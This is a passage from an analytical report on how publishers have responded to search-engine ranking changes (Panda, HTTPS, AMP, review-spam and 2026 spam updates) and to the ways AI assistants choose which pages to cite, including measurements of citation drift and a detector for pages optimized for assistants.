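Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, on February 24. It lowered the ranking of sites that copied from others or offered readers little, and raised sites with original research, in-depth reports or thoughtful analysis. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches and at first applied only in the United States.

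Google could check Panda's choice of sites against data from a Chrome extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their own search results. Panda did not use these blocks, yet it dealt with 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This is fairly good evidence that Panda initially picked out sites that readers disliked.

In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began using the blocks in its ranking "in some high-confidence situations". The blocks were then no longer an independent check on the ranking, so agreement between the two proved less. Publishers also had a reason to get people to block their rivals.

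The April version also assessed obscure sites that the first version could not, which affected about 2% of US searches. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda typically changed 6% to 9% of searches in the new languages. The smaller share could equally mean that publishers had begun to improve or that those languages had fewer content farms. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) followed the next April.

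There is less evidence about how publishers responded. In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011), Google advised them to concentrate on their visitors and complained that some had "fixated" on Panda. According to Search Engine Land's *Lookback*, the update hit websites of all sizes in many industries, so sites other than content farms also had a reason to change.

Google's percentages don't show what happened to the articles. A content farm could have hired better writers, deleted its worst pages or carried on with fewer readers, and the share of affected searches would have been the same. Panda shows how quickly a search engine can move traffic between sites, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so makes publishers write better pages.

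### Encryption as a ranking signal

The next case, HTTPS, is easier to study because anyone can check whether a site uses it. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a website and its visitors, so that nobody in between can read or alter a page. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (August 7, 2014) made it a factor in search ranking. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted Google as saying that the signal was "very lightweight" and affected fewer than 1% of searches, but that Google might strengthen it after giving site owners time to switch.

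Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, brought together several measurements up to early 2017:

| Measurement | Earlier | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 leading sites, HTTPS available | 39% (February 2016) | 54% |
| The same sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% |
| About a million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% |
| The same list, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% |
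| Web traffic on one network link in Japan | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% |

HTTPS use continued to rise, reaching 91.5% of mobile pages in 2025, according to HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), part of a survey of millions of websites.

Google's ranking signal probably explains only a small part of the spread of HTTPS. Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote that it encourages adoption "in theory". They credited the growth among leading sites to public demand and to new browser features that require HTTPS. For smaller sites, they credited Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates HTTPS requires, and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blamed technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the slow spread of encryption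 before then.

The timing also suggests the signal was weak. Felt and colleagues cite earlier research that found a 23% increase in the number of leading sites with certificates between 2012 and 2013, before Google rewarded them. Twenty months after the announcement, 70% of the million sites still did not offer HTTPS. Adoption varied widely between countries, although the signal applied to searches worldwide. In February 2017, people using Chrome on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States and 36% in Japan.

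Popular sites switched to HTTPS first. It was available on 87% of the top 100 sites, 60% of the top 10,000 and 40% of the top million. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported it. A slight ranking advantage should matter most to small sites in close competition, so they might have switched sooner if ranking had been the main motive. Cost and technical difficulty better fit the order in which sites switched.

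HTTPS is therefore weak evidence of how strongly publishers respond to a ranking reward. It is more useful as an example of a reward that did no harm when nearly everyone responded. Any site that uses valid HTTPS gives its visitors an encrypted connection, whatever its owner's motive. But now that nearly every page has it, HTTPS hardly helps a search engine choose between two pages, and it never showed whether a headphone reviewer had tested the headphones.

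### The page format that news sites needed

AMP (Accelerated Mobile Pages) is a page format that Google created to make pages load quickly on phones. According to Search Engine Land, Google made AMP a requirement in 2016 for Top Stories, a carousel of news articles in its search results. *Let's talk about AMP* says that publishers could hardly refuse to adopt the format, since a site without an AMP version of each article would lose most of its mobile search traffic.

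AMP is a better test of publishers' motives than HTTPS because Google later took the reward away. On May 28, 2020, Google (2020) said that pages would no longer need AMP to appear in Top Stories on phones. In April 2021, Google (2021) said that from mid-June any page that met its news policies could appear there, and that it would drop the badge that marked AMP results. Publishers could then keep AMP for its speed, or drop it if they had adopted it only for the placement.

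The share of Top Stories links that were not AMP pages rose within weeks. NewzDash, a tool that tracks news in search results, measured it at 12% at the start of July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Newzdash* (2021). Search Engine Roundtable reported 23% three weeks later, with a jump around July 15. The share then levelled off at about 25% in the United States.

The jump probably came from Google starting to show ordinary pages that already existed, since it was too sudden for publishers to have caused by rebuilding their sites. Publishers moved slowly. Digiday's *Even with a key advantage removed, Google's AMP likely to stay* had predicted that many would keep the format, and Search Engine Land, a search news site, explained that they feared losing traffic if they removed it. Search Engine Land's own AMP traffic fell by 34% between July and August 2021, and it decided to turn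 the format off that November.

In October 2025, W3Techs (2025) found AMP on only 0.2% of all websites and 1.6% of the top 1,000. These figures alone do not measure AMP's decline, because most websites never needed it and it was mainly useful to news publishers. But HTTP Archive links the decline to the end of the Top Stories requirement.

Publishers had other reasons to leave AMP. Media Operator's *Publishers are reconsidering Google AMP* reported that Twitter had stopped sending mobile readers to AMP pages, and that a group of US states had accused Google of deliberately slowing advertisements on non-AMP pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *How It's Going After Removing Google AMP Pages 3 Weeks Ago* (2023) reported that the site had removed its AMP pages because tracking visits to them with Google's new analytics software took extra work, and that its overall traffic had not changed.

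The Markup's *As Antitrust Pressure Mounts, Google to Pull Back Benefit to News Sites* (2020) linked Google's decision to drop the AMP requirement with growing pressure from competition authorities. Because that pressure may have contributed to the decision, the end of the requirement is not evidence that AMP had stopped being a sign of a fast page.

Google began to reward pages that loaded quickly, responded quickly and kept a stable layout, instead of pages that used the format. Publishers could meet these standards in any way they liked. HTTP Archive found that pages' scores on these measures rose for several years and then levelled off. In 2025, about 60% of pages were rated good on desktop computers and just over half on phones. Faster devices and connections probably account for some of the gain.

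In late 2021, Google no longer favoured AMP, but many publishers still maintained their AMP pages. What was on the web therefore depended on past ranking rules as well as the current one, whereas in most of the theory it depends only on the current one.

### A year of product reviews

The most detailed measurements of spam and ranking updates concern the kind of page the headphone site publishes. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. About every two weeks from October 2022, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. Google substantially updated its ranking eleven times during that time.

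Affiliate links, the commission-earning shop links that the headphone site also uses, appeared on 29% of the pages in Google's results and 42% of those in Bing's. The share was 18% for a simple research search engine that mainly matches words, and only 2.35% in a large collection of popular web pages. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more affiliate links, and they were longer and more repetitive on average.

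Bevendorff and colleagues also sorted the most common websites by hand, because an affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest. They classed only one of the 45 sites from Google's results as an authentic review site. Fourteen were magazines or newspapers that also reviewed products, seven were review farms and four were spam. The rest were shops and social media.

Google's updates reduced the spam. After updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the results, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, that number kept rising until about January 2023. All three services draw on the same web, so the difference suggests that Google's updates caused the fall. Smaller drops followed updates in February and April 2023.

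Between updates, pages with affiliate links slowly regained their positions. Spam sites rarely lasted long, but others replaced them. Some review farms vanished after an update and later returned. Search engines and spammers took turns adjusting, and Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that neither side gained a lasting advantage.

Some spammers gained a good reputation with what looked like a genuine review site and later filled it with products copied from Amazon. Other spam sites were probably older domains that somebody had bought or hijacked. Both methods can exploit a ranking system that rates sites by their past behaviour.

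The writing did not seem to improve even when spam declined. The variety of words on a page fell steadily in all three services' results. This is a rough measure of quality, since longer texts repeat more words even when they are well written. AI writing tools also spread that year, so the drop in variety may not be a response to ranking.

Bing's results changed even more than Google's in 2023. Between February and August, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited from Google's updates. If a spammer closes a site because Google no longer sends it visitors, the site disappears from Bing too. One search engine's policy can therefore reduce spam in another's results, which also makes Bing a less reliable comparison for Google's later updates.

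### Mass production and borrowed reputations

Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top 30 sites in the review searches. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that a respected publication could make good money from a separate section of low-quality reviews.

In March 2024, Google announced new spam policies. One prohibited "site reputation abuse", in which a well-ranked site publishes another company's pages so that they rank higher because of that site's reputation. Another prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to win rankings, whether people or software write them. Google gave publishers until May to comply with the site reputation policy.

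*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a broader study, compared Google's results for the same searches from October 2023 onwards. By March 2024, on average, only 35.7% of the pages originally returned for a search still appeared. Yet the average quality of the websites hardly changed over the study period, which included three general updates and two spam updates.

This is not a direct test of the 2024 policies. An average can hide improvement in particular kinds of search, such as product reviews. More importantly, a measure of a whole website's quality cannot detect a section rented to another company. If a newspaper hosts another company's bad headphone reviews, they count as pages from a reputable site. Removing them from search results would help readers without raising the average, and could lower it if the replacement came from an honest but little-known site.

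### The spam updates of 2026

Google has continued to change its defences against spam. It released an update on June 24, 2026, which Southern (2026) counted as the second of the year in *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*. The third began on August 18 and applied worldwide and in every language (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update*). Google released another on September 24 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*).

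Publishers had to infer what Google's August 2026 spam update targeted by looking at which sites lost rankings. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected reports that it mainly affected mass-produced AI text. Gabe (2026), in *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, described four anonymous sites that had lost rankings. One used templates and AI to generate pages on a subject where bad advice could seriously harm readers. Gabe also looked at sites with affiliate links and little original content.

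These reports suggest what the update penalized but cannot establish it. Gabe is a consultant who advises companies on search rankings, and some of the affected companies had come to him for help. Sites with similar AI text that kept their rankings would have had no reason to contact him. Schwartz (2026) warned in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that an update could also hit innocent sites. A handful of cases cannot show how often that happened.

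The five weeks between the two spam updates do not measure how quickly publishers respond. Gabe compares spam updates to software patches, which deal with spam that the main ranking system has missed. The September update may therefore have addressed a different weakness, rather than spammers' adaptation to the previous update.

Gabe adds that a site can recover if it removes its spam and Google detects no more of it for several months. This gives a publisher with an established site a reason to clean up, but a spammer who can start again on another domain has much less reason to wait.

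Later updates may be harder for researchers outside Google to study. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade reports that Google has been sending altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. The alteration affected 8% of one tracker's pages after September 13, and the company Ahrefs put the range at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. The altered pages showed forums and social media in place of the sites the trackers were following. Anyone who used such data to study the September update could have mistaken the alteration for an effect of the update.

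### Costly signals and cheap ones

The cases suggest that a signal's cost matters less than what readers get when a publisher copies it:

| Signal | Can a publisher copy it without helping readers? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | No, since valid use encrypts the connection | Nearly universal by 2025 |
| AMP | Hardly, but it required one particular format | Rare after the reward ended |
| Measured page speed | With difficulty, if the data come from real visits | Years of gains, then a plateau |
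| A site's reputation | Yes, by buying a domain or renting space on a site | New policy in 2024 |
| The look of a thorough review | Yes, with long text and no testing | Spam returned between updates |

Let's Encrypt made HTTPS certificates free, but this did not make HTTPS a harmful ranking signal, because a free certificate protects visitors as well as an expensive one.

The effort needed to fake a signal helps keep it reliable, but technology can reduce that effort. A long, well-organized review once took a writer several hours, so its length was some evidence of effort. A language model can now produce one almost immediately.

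A program can check encryption and loading speed, the signals that succeeded, but neither has much to do with whether a page's claims are true. Panda and the spam updates tried to judge something closer to what readers want, and Google kept having to revise them. None of these signals both closely tracked whether a page's claims were true and kept working once publishers knew about it.

### From rankings to citations

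Some of this history applies directly to assistants because they use the same search systems. Gabe notes that a site hit by a spam update can also drop out of AI Overviews, and out of ChatGPT's answers when ChatGPT draws on Google's results. The contest between review spammers and search engines therefore also affects what these assistants can cite.

Search companies often told publishers what they wanted. Google asked site owners to adopt HTTPS and gave them time to do it. News sites had more than a year's notice that they would no longer need AMP. Google has been vaguer about its spam updates, but it announces when they begin. An AI assistant's operator may say nothing, and when ChatGPT's citations drop without notice, publishers have to guess why.

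Publishers who have to guess how assistants choose sources may adopt signals that no assistant rewards. HTTP Archive found that about 2% of websites had an llms.txt file, a simplified summary of the site for language models, even though Google had said it didn't use such files. One plugin had generated nearly 40% of them, so many owners may not have known they had one. A platform's default settings can change thousands of sites without their owners deciding to change anything, and support from publishing platforms also helped HTTPS spread.

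A larger difference is that search engines rewarded compliance with visits. A news site could justify building AMP pages because Top Stories sent it readers, whereas an assistant sends fewer readers to a site that makes an expensive improvement.

The loss of visits may also change who produces spam. The sites that Bevendorff and colleagues studied earned money only when somebody opened the page and followed a link to a shop. *GEOHunter* (2026) points out that assistants create a route to influence that "needs no reader at all". Assistants could therefore make affiliate spam less profitable while giving manufacturers more reason to promote products on pages nobody visits.

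When users don't visit pages, the assistant's operator also loses a source of information about which pages are bad. In 2011, people could open a content farm's article, see that it was useless and block the site, and Google could compare its rankings with the sites they blocked. Someone who buys poor headphones on an assistant's advice may never have seen the page behind the recommendation, and in that case can't report it.

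## Measurements of what deployed assistants cite

Publishers can see some of the pages that assistants cite, and many try to work out from them what leads an assistant to cite a page. But cited pages differ from other pages in many ways. If an assistant often cites a famous magazine whose reviews have FAQ blocks, the FAQ blocks may not be the reason.

### Comparing pages of the same website

Chen and Koudas dealt with this problem by comparing each page only with other pages on the same website. They collected answers for 90 days, from June 24 to September 21, 2026. Every day they sent the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet in the United States, a market with a few large brands. They sent another 55 about software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals, where the vendors are small and little known. Together, the two collections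 contain 158,099 answers and 468,037 citations.

In the home internet market, they measured 14 features of about 12,000 pages. Citations were most strongly associated with how closely a page's best-matching paragraph matched any of the questions in meaning. Pages whose best paragraph matched more closely by one standard deviation (a typical difference between pages) had 15.5% more citations. Pages whose titles matched more closely by the same amount had 14.1% more. Both associations were larger for pages from third parties, such as reviewers, than for the internet providers' own pages.

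The headphone site might therefore gain from a paragraph about aircraft noise, if travellers ask about it. The paragraph could be anywhere on the page, since the passage that best matched the question was typically almost halfway down. Retitling the review as a question is less promising, because titles closer to the user's question were associated with 16.8% more citations from Gemini but no more from ChatGPT, which rewrites questions before it searches.

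A close match mainly predicted which questions a page would be cited for. It barely predicted how often the page would be cited, and it is not evidence that the page is accurate.

### Features that only seem to help

Guides to GEO often recommend FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author details and structured data. Chen and Koudas found that pages with these features did get more citations when they compared pages across all websites:

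| Feature | Citations, comparing across websites | Citations, comparing within websites |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author details | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page, by one standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. The comparison across websites is misleading because the sites that assistants cite most, for whatever reason, also use these features more. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

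Suppose a magazine and a small site each have 100 headphone reviews. Every magazine review gets 20 citations and every review on the small site gets 5, with or without an FAQ block. The magazine has FAQ blocks on 80 of its reviews and the small site on 20. Across both sites, reviews with an FAQ block average 17 citations and the others average 8, even though adding an FAQ block to a review wouldn't get it any more citations. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

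If FAQ blocks made an assistant rank a whole site higher, comparing pages within that site would miss the effect, because pages without the blocks would benefit too. The results also don't rule out a small benefit from summary boxes. But a publisher who adds FAQ blocks everywhere after hearing that they bring 18% more citations is probably changing pages for a benefit that doesn't exist.

### Retrieval and memory

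For ChatGPT, all the page features together account for only 2.8% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website.

To look for the rest, Chen and Koudas sent the home internet questions to the models 13 more times, up to October 7, and recorded the searches and their results. Every page ChatGPT cited had come up in its searches. On average, it consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but under 4% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often a page came up and how often it ranked near the top together explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website.

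The 32% for retrieval and the 2.8% for page features are not the effects of two separate causes. An assistant can cite only pages it has retrieved, so measuring retrieval partly measures citation itself, and a page's text can affect whether a search finds it. The comparison shows at which step pages lose citations, but not why. How well a page's text matched the searches explained little of its rank, and the other signals that affect rank are unknown. In the market of small software vendors, retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%, a difference that could be due to chance.

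Ranking well in an ordinary search engine did little to help a page get retrieved by ChatGPT. For the same searches, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved did not appear in Google's first 50 results, although half of them came from websites that did.

Of the brands that ChatGPT brought up unprompted, 46% appeared on none of the cited pages, so the model apparently named them from memory. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it that the names meant nothing. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. *Some Brands On ChatGPT’s Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) likewise reported that brands ChatGPT rarely named without searching appeared less often when it searched, even when the pages it cited covered them.

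Lesser-known companies depend more on what others publish about them. The odds that ChatGPT's answer named one of the small software vendors were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page also named it, and about four times as high for the large internet providers. A little-known headphone manufacturer therefore has more reason than a famous one to seek coverage on other people's websites, whether by honest or dishonest means.

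All these results come from small models: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar. Chen and Koudas used the companies' developer interfaces, not the apps that most people use. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, described a test in which OpenAI's developer interface cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. This mismatch matters particularly because Chen and Koudas studied pages within websites. Their questions also came from work for companies that use the researchers' monitoring platform, not from a sample of what people ask.

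### How quickly citations change

A page that wins citations may not keep them. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation among a site's pages any two periods had in common:

| | Two weeks apart | Ten weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

If the headphone site ranked its reviews by how often ChatGPT cited them in early July, that ranking would poorly predict the one in September. Perplexity's figures are based on fewer citations because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

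Some of the instability is random. ChatGPT writes new searches each time, and two runs on the same day had only 15% of their cited pages in common. But the overlap also shrank as the periods compared got further apart, which random rewording alone wouldn't cause. Something else must have been changing gradually, such as the search results, the pages or the models.

### Different assistants, different sources

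Products from the same company cite different pages. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues put 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash and recorded any AI Overviews that appeared. Of the pages returned by either Google Search or an AI Overview, an average of 18% appeared in both. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini was 11%.

Ordinary search engines also differ from one another. In a smaller test that gave more weight to top results, Google's ordinary results resembled Bing's even less than they resembled Google's AI Overviews. But most publishers could ignore Bing because it has far fewer users than Google.

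Google's AI products mostly cited large, well-known websites less often than Google Search did. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied the first result for 53% of queries in Google Search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. Educational and government institutions also appeared less often in the AI products, while YouTube appeared more often. Citing less popular websites could help a small headphone site, but smaller sources are not always good. For questions about politicians, 15.0% of Gemini's sources that had a credibility rating were rated questionable, compared with 10.6% of Google Search's.

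Grossman and colleagues found 21 large publishers, including the BBC, *The New York Times* and *Consumer Reports*, that appeared regularly in Google Search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini. All of them blocked Google-Extended in their robots.txt files, which keeps a site's content out of Gemini's training and answers.

According to Google, this setting does not affect AI Overviews. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, after accounting for the sites' popularity and subject. Blocking may not be the cause, since sites that block may differ in other ways, such as having paywalls. Blocking also doesn't always prevent citation. Chen and Koudas found that 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited had instructions for its search crawler to stay out.

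Chinese assistants vary just as much. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, three times each, in both their apps and their web versions. Some of the researchers belong to an institute of Aidso, the monitoring tool that collected the answers. News sites, industry portals and social media received 69% of the 160,860 citations, and companies' own websites received 13%. By contrast, when Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT about home internet, 64% of its citations went to providers' own websites.

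The app and website of a single assistant could also cite different pages. About 41% of the pages DeepSeek cited appeared in both versions, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. A publisher who monitors only one version may learn little about the other.

Zhen and colleagues' findings could encourage publishers to produce more pages. A brand that appeared in only one of the pages cited for an answer was named in the answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a brand that appeared in eleven or more. The pattern held among brands of similar overall frequency. It may mean only that the most suitable brands for a question get the most coverage, but a manufacturer could easily take it as a reason to increase its mentions.

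The study also found that, for time-sensitive questions, the number of cited pages halved with every additional 39 days since publication, compared with 68 days for the least time-sensitive questions. The researchers did not know how many older pages the assistants could have cited, so these figures do not show that a page loses half its citations in that time. The pattern still gives publishers a motive to put out new versions of their pages, even when they have nothing new to report.

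### The falls in ChatGPT citations

*ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% although their Google rankings were stable. Other publishers may have lost much less than 90%.

Companies that monitor assistants had already recorded several large swings in ChatGPT's citations. According to Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the average number of citations in a ChatGPT answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4 around December 1, 2025. seoClarity, which tracked five countries, found that citations dropped sharply on March 8 and April 19, 2026, then rebounded in May towards their pre-March level.

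Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) published data from the monitoring company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell in August. The share averaged 3.83% in the three weeks to August 7, was below 1% by August 14, and then averaged 0.52% until August 17. Reddit said the change had "no meaningful impact" on its business.

seoClarity attributed the March and April drops to a change OpenAI made to how ChatGPT selects sources, and stable Google rankings support that explanation. Promptwatch also thought such a change was the most likely cause of Reddit's fall but could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. A change at OpenAI would not explain why Reddit's citations also fell over the same period by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode.

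Others think that ChatGPT's citations follow Google's rankings. Ray's *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* examined 11 sites that had become much less visible in Google. Stan Ventures quotes Ray's conclusion that such sites will probably get fewer citations from ChatGPT too. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow [Case Study]* describes a site that kept only some of its ChatGPT citations after Google penalized it for mass-produced content. These cases suggest that losing visibility in Google can reduce a site's ChatGPT citations, but they cannot explain the losses at publishers whose Google rankings held steady.

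An earlier fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia coincided with Google's removal of a setting that let software fetch many results at once. Some observers inferred from the timing that the removal caused the fall, but Stan Ventures notes that many of the affected pages already ranked near the top, where ChatGPT could have found them without the setting.

A policy that disfavors one type of page could also hurt the publishers that rely on it. Seer Interactive's *The listicle window is closing in AI search* reported that publishers of "best of" lists, including Forbes, were losing citations. In a separate analysis, Seer Interactive found that Gemini's citations of such lists had fallen by 40%. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health, research and regulators' sites had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited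 sources in the United States, while explanatory sites had fallen. A magazine that depends on lists and explainers could lose heavily if assistants generally preferred original sources.

Part of a fall in citations can come from how people count them. Southern adds that ChatGPT answered most questions from free, logged-out users without searching. If ChatGPT searched half as often but chose the same pages when it did, the headphone site's citations would halve. Measuring a site's share of all citations avoids this problem, but that share shrinks when answers cite more sources. A site cited once in every answer would have seen its share drop from 17.5% to 9.6% when the average answer went from 5.7 citations to 10.4, without losing any citations.

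Ordinary drift is an unlikely cause of a 90% fall at a large publisher, because gains and losses across thousands of pages would mostly cancel out. A change in source selection fits better, but the data don't show whether the change affected particular publishers, particular types of page or how often ChatGPT searches. Changes in citations also differ between assistants. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reported that TikTok gained citations on all four AI platforms studied, even though ChatGPT cited social media less overall.

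### Learning from a noisy signal

Suppose ChatGPT cites the headphone site in 30% of answers to a certain question, and the two writers want to know whether an edit has raised that to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 1,400 answers from before the edit and 1,400 from after it. They would also need to track some unedited pages, in case ChatGPT changed in the meantime.

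A large publisher with monitoring software can do this. When Chen and Koudas combined 90 days of daily answers, chance accounted for only about 10% of the variation in citations. Noise therefore slows down small publishers more than large ones.

Publishing many pages requires much less knowledge of the policy. If each of 20 pages independently has a 3% chance of being cited, the chance that an assistant cites at least one is about 46%. Real pages on one site are not independent, and extra pages add little if they don't match what people ask. But Chen and Koudas found that websites with more authority, measured mainly by links and popularity, had more cited pages but not more citations per page. This is consistent with breadth increasing a site's citations, though it doesn't prove that adding pages would do so.

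Unpredictable policies can push companies in the same direction. After Reddit's fall, Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Burson told Axios that brands should be "engaged on many different channels", because some will rise and others fall. Rubel also wanted brands to back their claims with good information, but a brand can spread across many channels without doing so.

Noise and secrecy thus make it harder to fine-tune a page, but they do less to discourage mass production. A broad policy change can still hurt mass producers, as may have happened to the publishers of "best of" lists. Secrecy can also hide the benefit of real improvements. If the two reviewers spend a month testing headphones and their citations then fall because ChatGPT has started searching less, they may conclude that testing doesn't help. A publisher with thousands of pages would see the same fall on pages it hadn't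 changed, which would suggest another cause.

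## Measurements of pages written to be cited

If publishers respond to what assistants cite, their pages should differ from those they wrote a few years ago. Researchers have looked for this difference by judging the text of individual pages and by tracing who published them.

### A detector for edits

A program that looks for generative engine optimization (GEO) can easily detect AI writing instead, because publishers often use a language model to make the edits. *GEO-Flag* tested Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on pages whose history was known. Pangram flagged most of the optimized pages, but also about 81% of the AI-written articles that nobody had optimized.

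To train a better detector, the researchers began with 400 pages that people had written before October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Language models polished the grammar and phrasing of each page and wrote a new article with the same main facts. The researchers then applied eight kinds of GEO, one of them by hand, to the human and AI originals. This gave them 2,000 optimized texts and 1,200 others.

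The detector gives each text a score, and its training used two kinds of pairs:

- An original and its optimized version. The optimized version had to score higher by a set margin.
- An original and its polished version. The two scores had to stay close together.

Both texts in a pair have the same origin, so knowing whether a person or a model wrote the original doesn't help tell them apart. If the headphone site corrected a review's grammar, the review's score should hardly change, but stuffing the review with keywords and quotations should raise it.

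The detector's F1 score was 0.944 on texts for 120 questions not used in training. F1 combines the share of optimized texts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The same model scored 0.862 without the pairs.

The researchers then took 1,000 real user queries and the links that Grossman and colleagues had collected for those queries from Google Search and Gemini. In late July 2026, the researchers could read 10,095 of the 13,985 linked pages. The detector flagged 898 of the readable pages, or 8.90%.

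### What false positives do to the 8.90%

When most pages are not optimized, even a small error rate on those pages produces many wrong flags. If *p* is the true share of optimized pages, *r* the share of them that the detector finds and *f* the share of other pages that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The scores from the main test imply that the detector wrongly flagged 16 of 360 texts, or 4.4%, and found 91.7% of the optimized ones. At those rates, a flagged share of 8.90% means only 5.1% of pages are optimized. Of 10,000 pages, the detector would flag about 470 correctly and 420 by mistake.

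In a second test, people had written all the unoptimized pages before October 2022. The detector wrongly flagged 3 of these 281 pages and missed 11% of the optimized pages. At these error rates, the two errors cancel out almost exactly, and the estimate stays at 8.9%.

AI writing explains much of the difference between the tests. In the main test, the detector wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 AI-written articles (11.7%) but only 2 of the 240 texts that people had originally written. At the rate for AI-written articles, it would have flagged more than 8.90% of the audited pages even if nobody had optimized any of them.

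| Source of the false-positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Optimized pages found | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test, old pages by people | 1.1% | 89.0% | 8.9% |
| Audited pages dated outside 2023–2026 | 4.1% | 91.7% (assumed) | 5.5% |
| Main test, one third AI-written | 4.4% | 91.7% | 5.1% |
| AI-written articles in the main test | 11.7% | 91.7% (assumed) | 0% |

The second row uses a rough check from the audit itself, which includes 292 pages whose last recorded change falls outside 2023 to 2026, presumably nearly all before 2023. Hardly anyone can have edited those pages for assistants, yet the detector flagged 12 of them.

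These rates may not apply to the whole audit, because the unoptimized texts in the tests came from, or retold, pages on 14 well-known sites such as Wikipedia and the BBC, while the audit also covered shops and videos. The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of the 54 from Amazon. One of those 11 was a listing for a phone plan, with short statements of its price, data allowance and coverage abroad. The researchers considered such statements strong signs of GEO, but shops have long written their listings this way for customers.

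### The rise since 2024

The detector flagged more of the recently changed pages:

| Declared year of last change | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 2.42% |
| 2024 | 299 | 7.02% |
| 2025 | 578 | 12.80% |
| 2026 | 642 | 16.36% |
| No usable date | 8,119 | 8.40% |

Chance could explain the step from 2025 to 2026, but not the whole rise since 2024. The spread of AI writing could explain more of that rise. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 18% of that in consumers' complaints about financial services. People who file complaints are not trying to be cited, so AI writing can spread quickly without GEO.

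If models wrote a fifth of ordinary pages in the 2024 group and half of those in the 2026 group, the corrected share of optimized pages would still rise from 4.5% to 11.8%, using the error rates from the main test. The rise would disappear completely only if ordinary pages went from entirely human-written to entirely AI-written. AI writing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, provided that the detector's error rates on the web are about the same as in the test.

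The dates are a bigger problem, because only a fifth of the pages had a usable one and publishers set it themselves. Grossman and colleagues collected the links in December 2025, so the pages dated 2026 are older pages that publishers later changed or merely redated. Publishers who keep revising their pages probably also care most about being found, so the most recently changed pages might have had the highest rate in any year, even if GEO was not spreading. The researchers call the rise a descriptive trend, not evidence of growing adoption.

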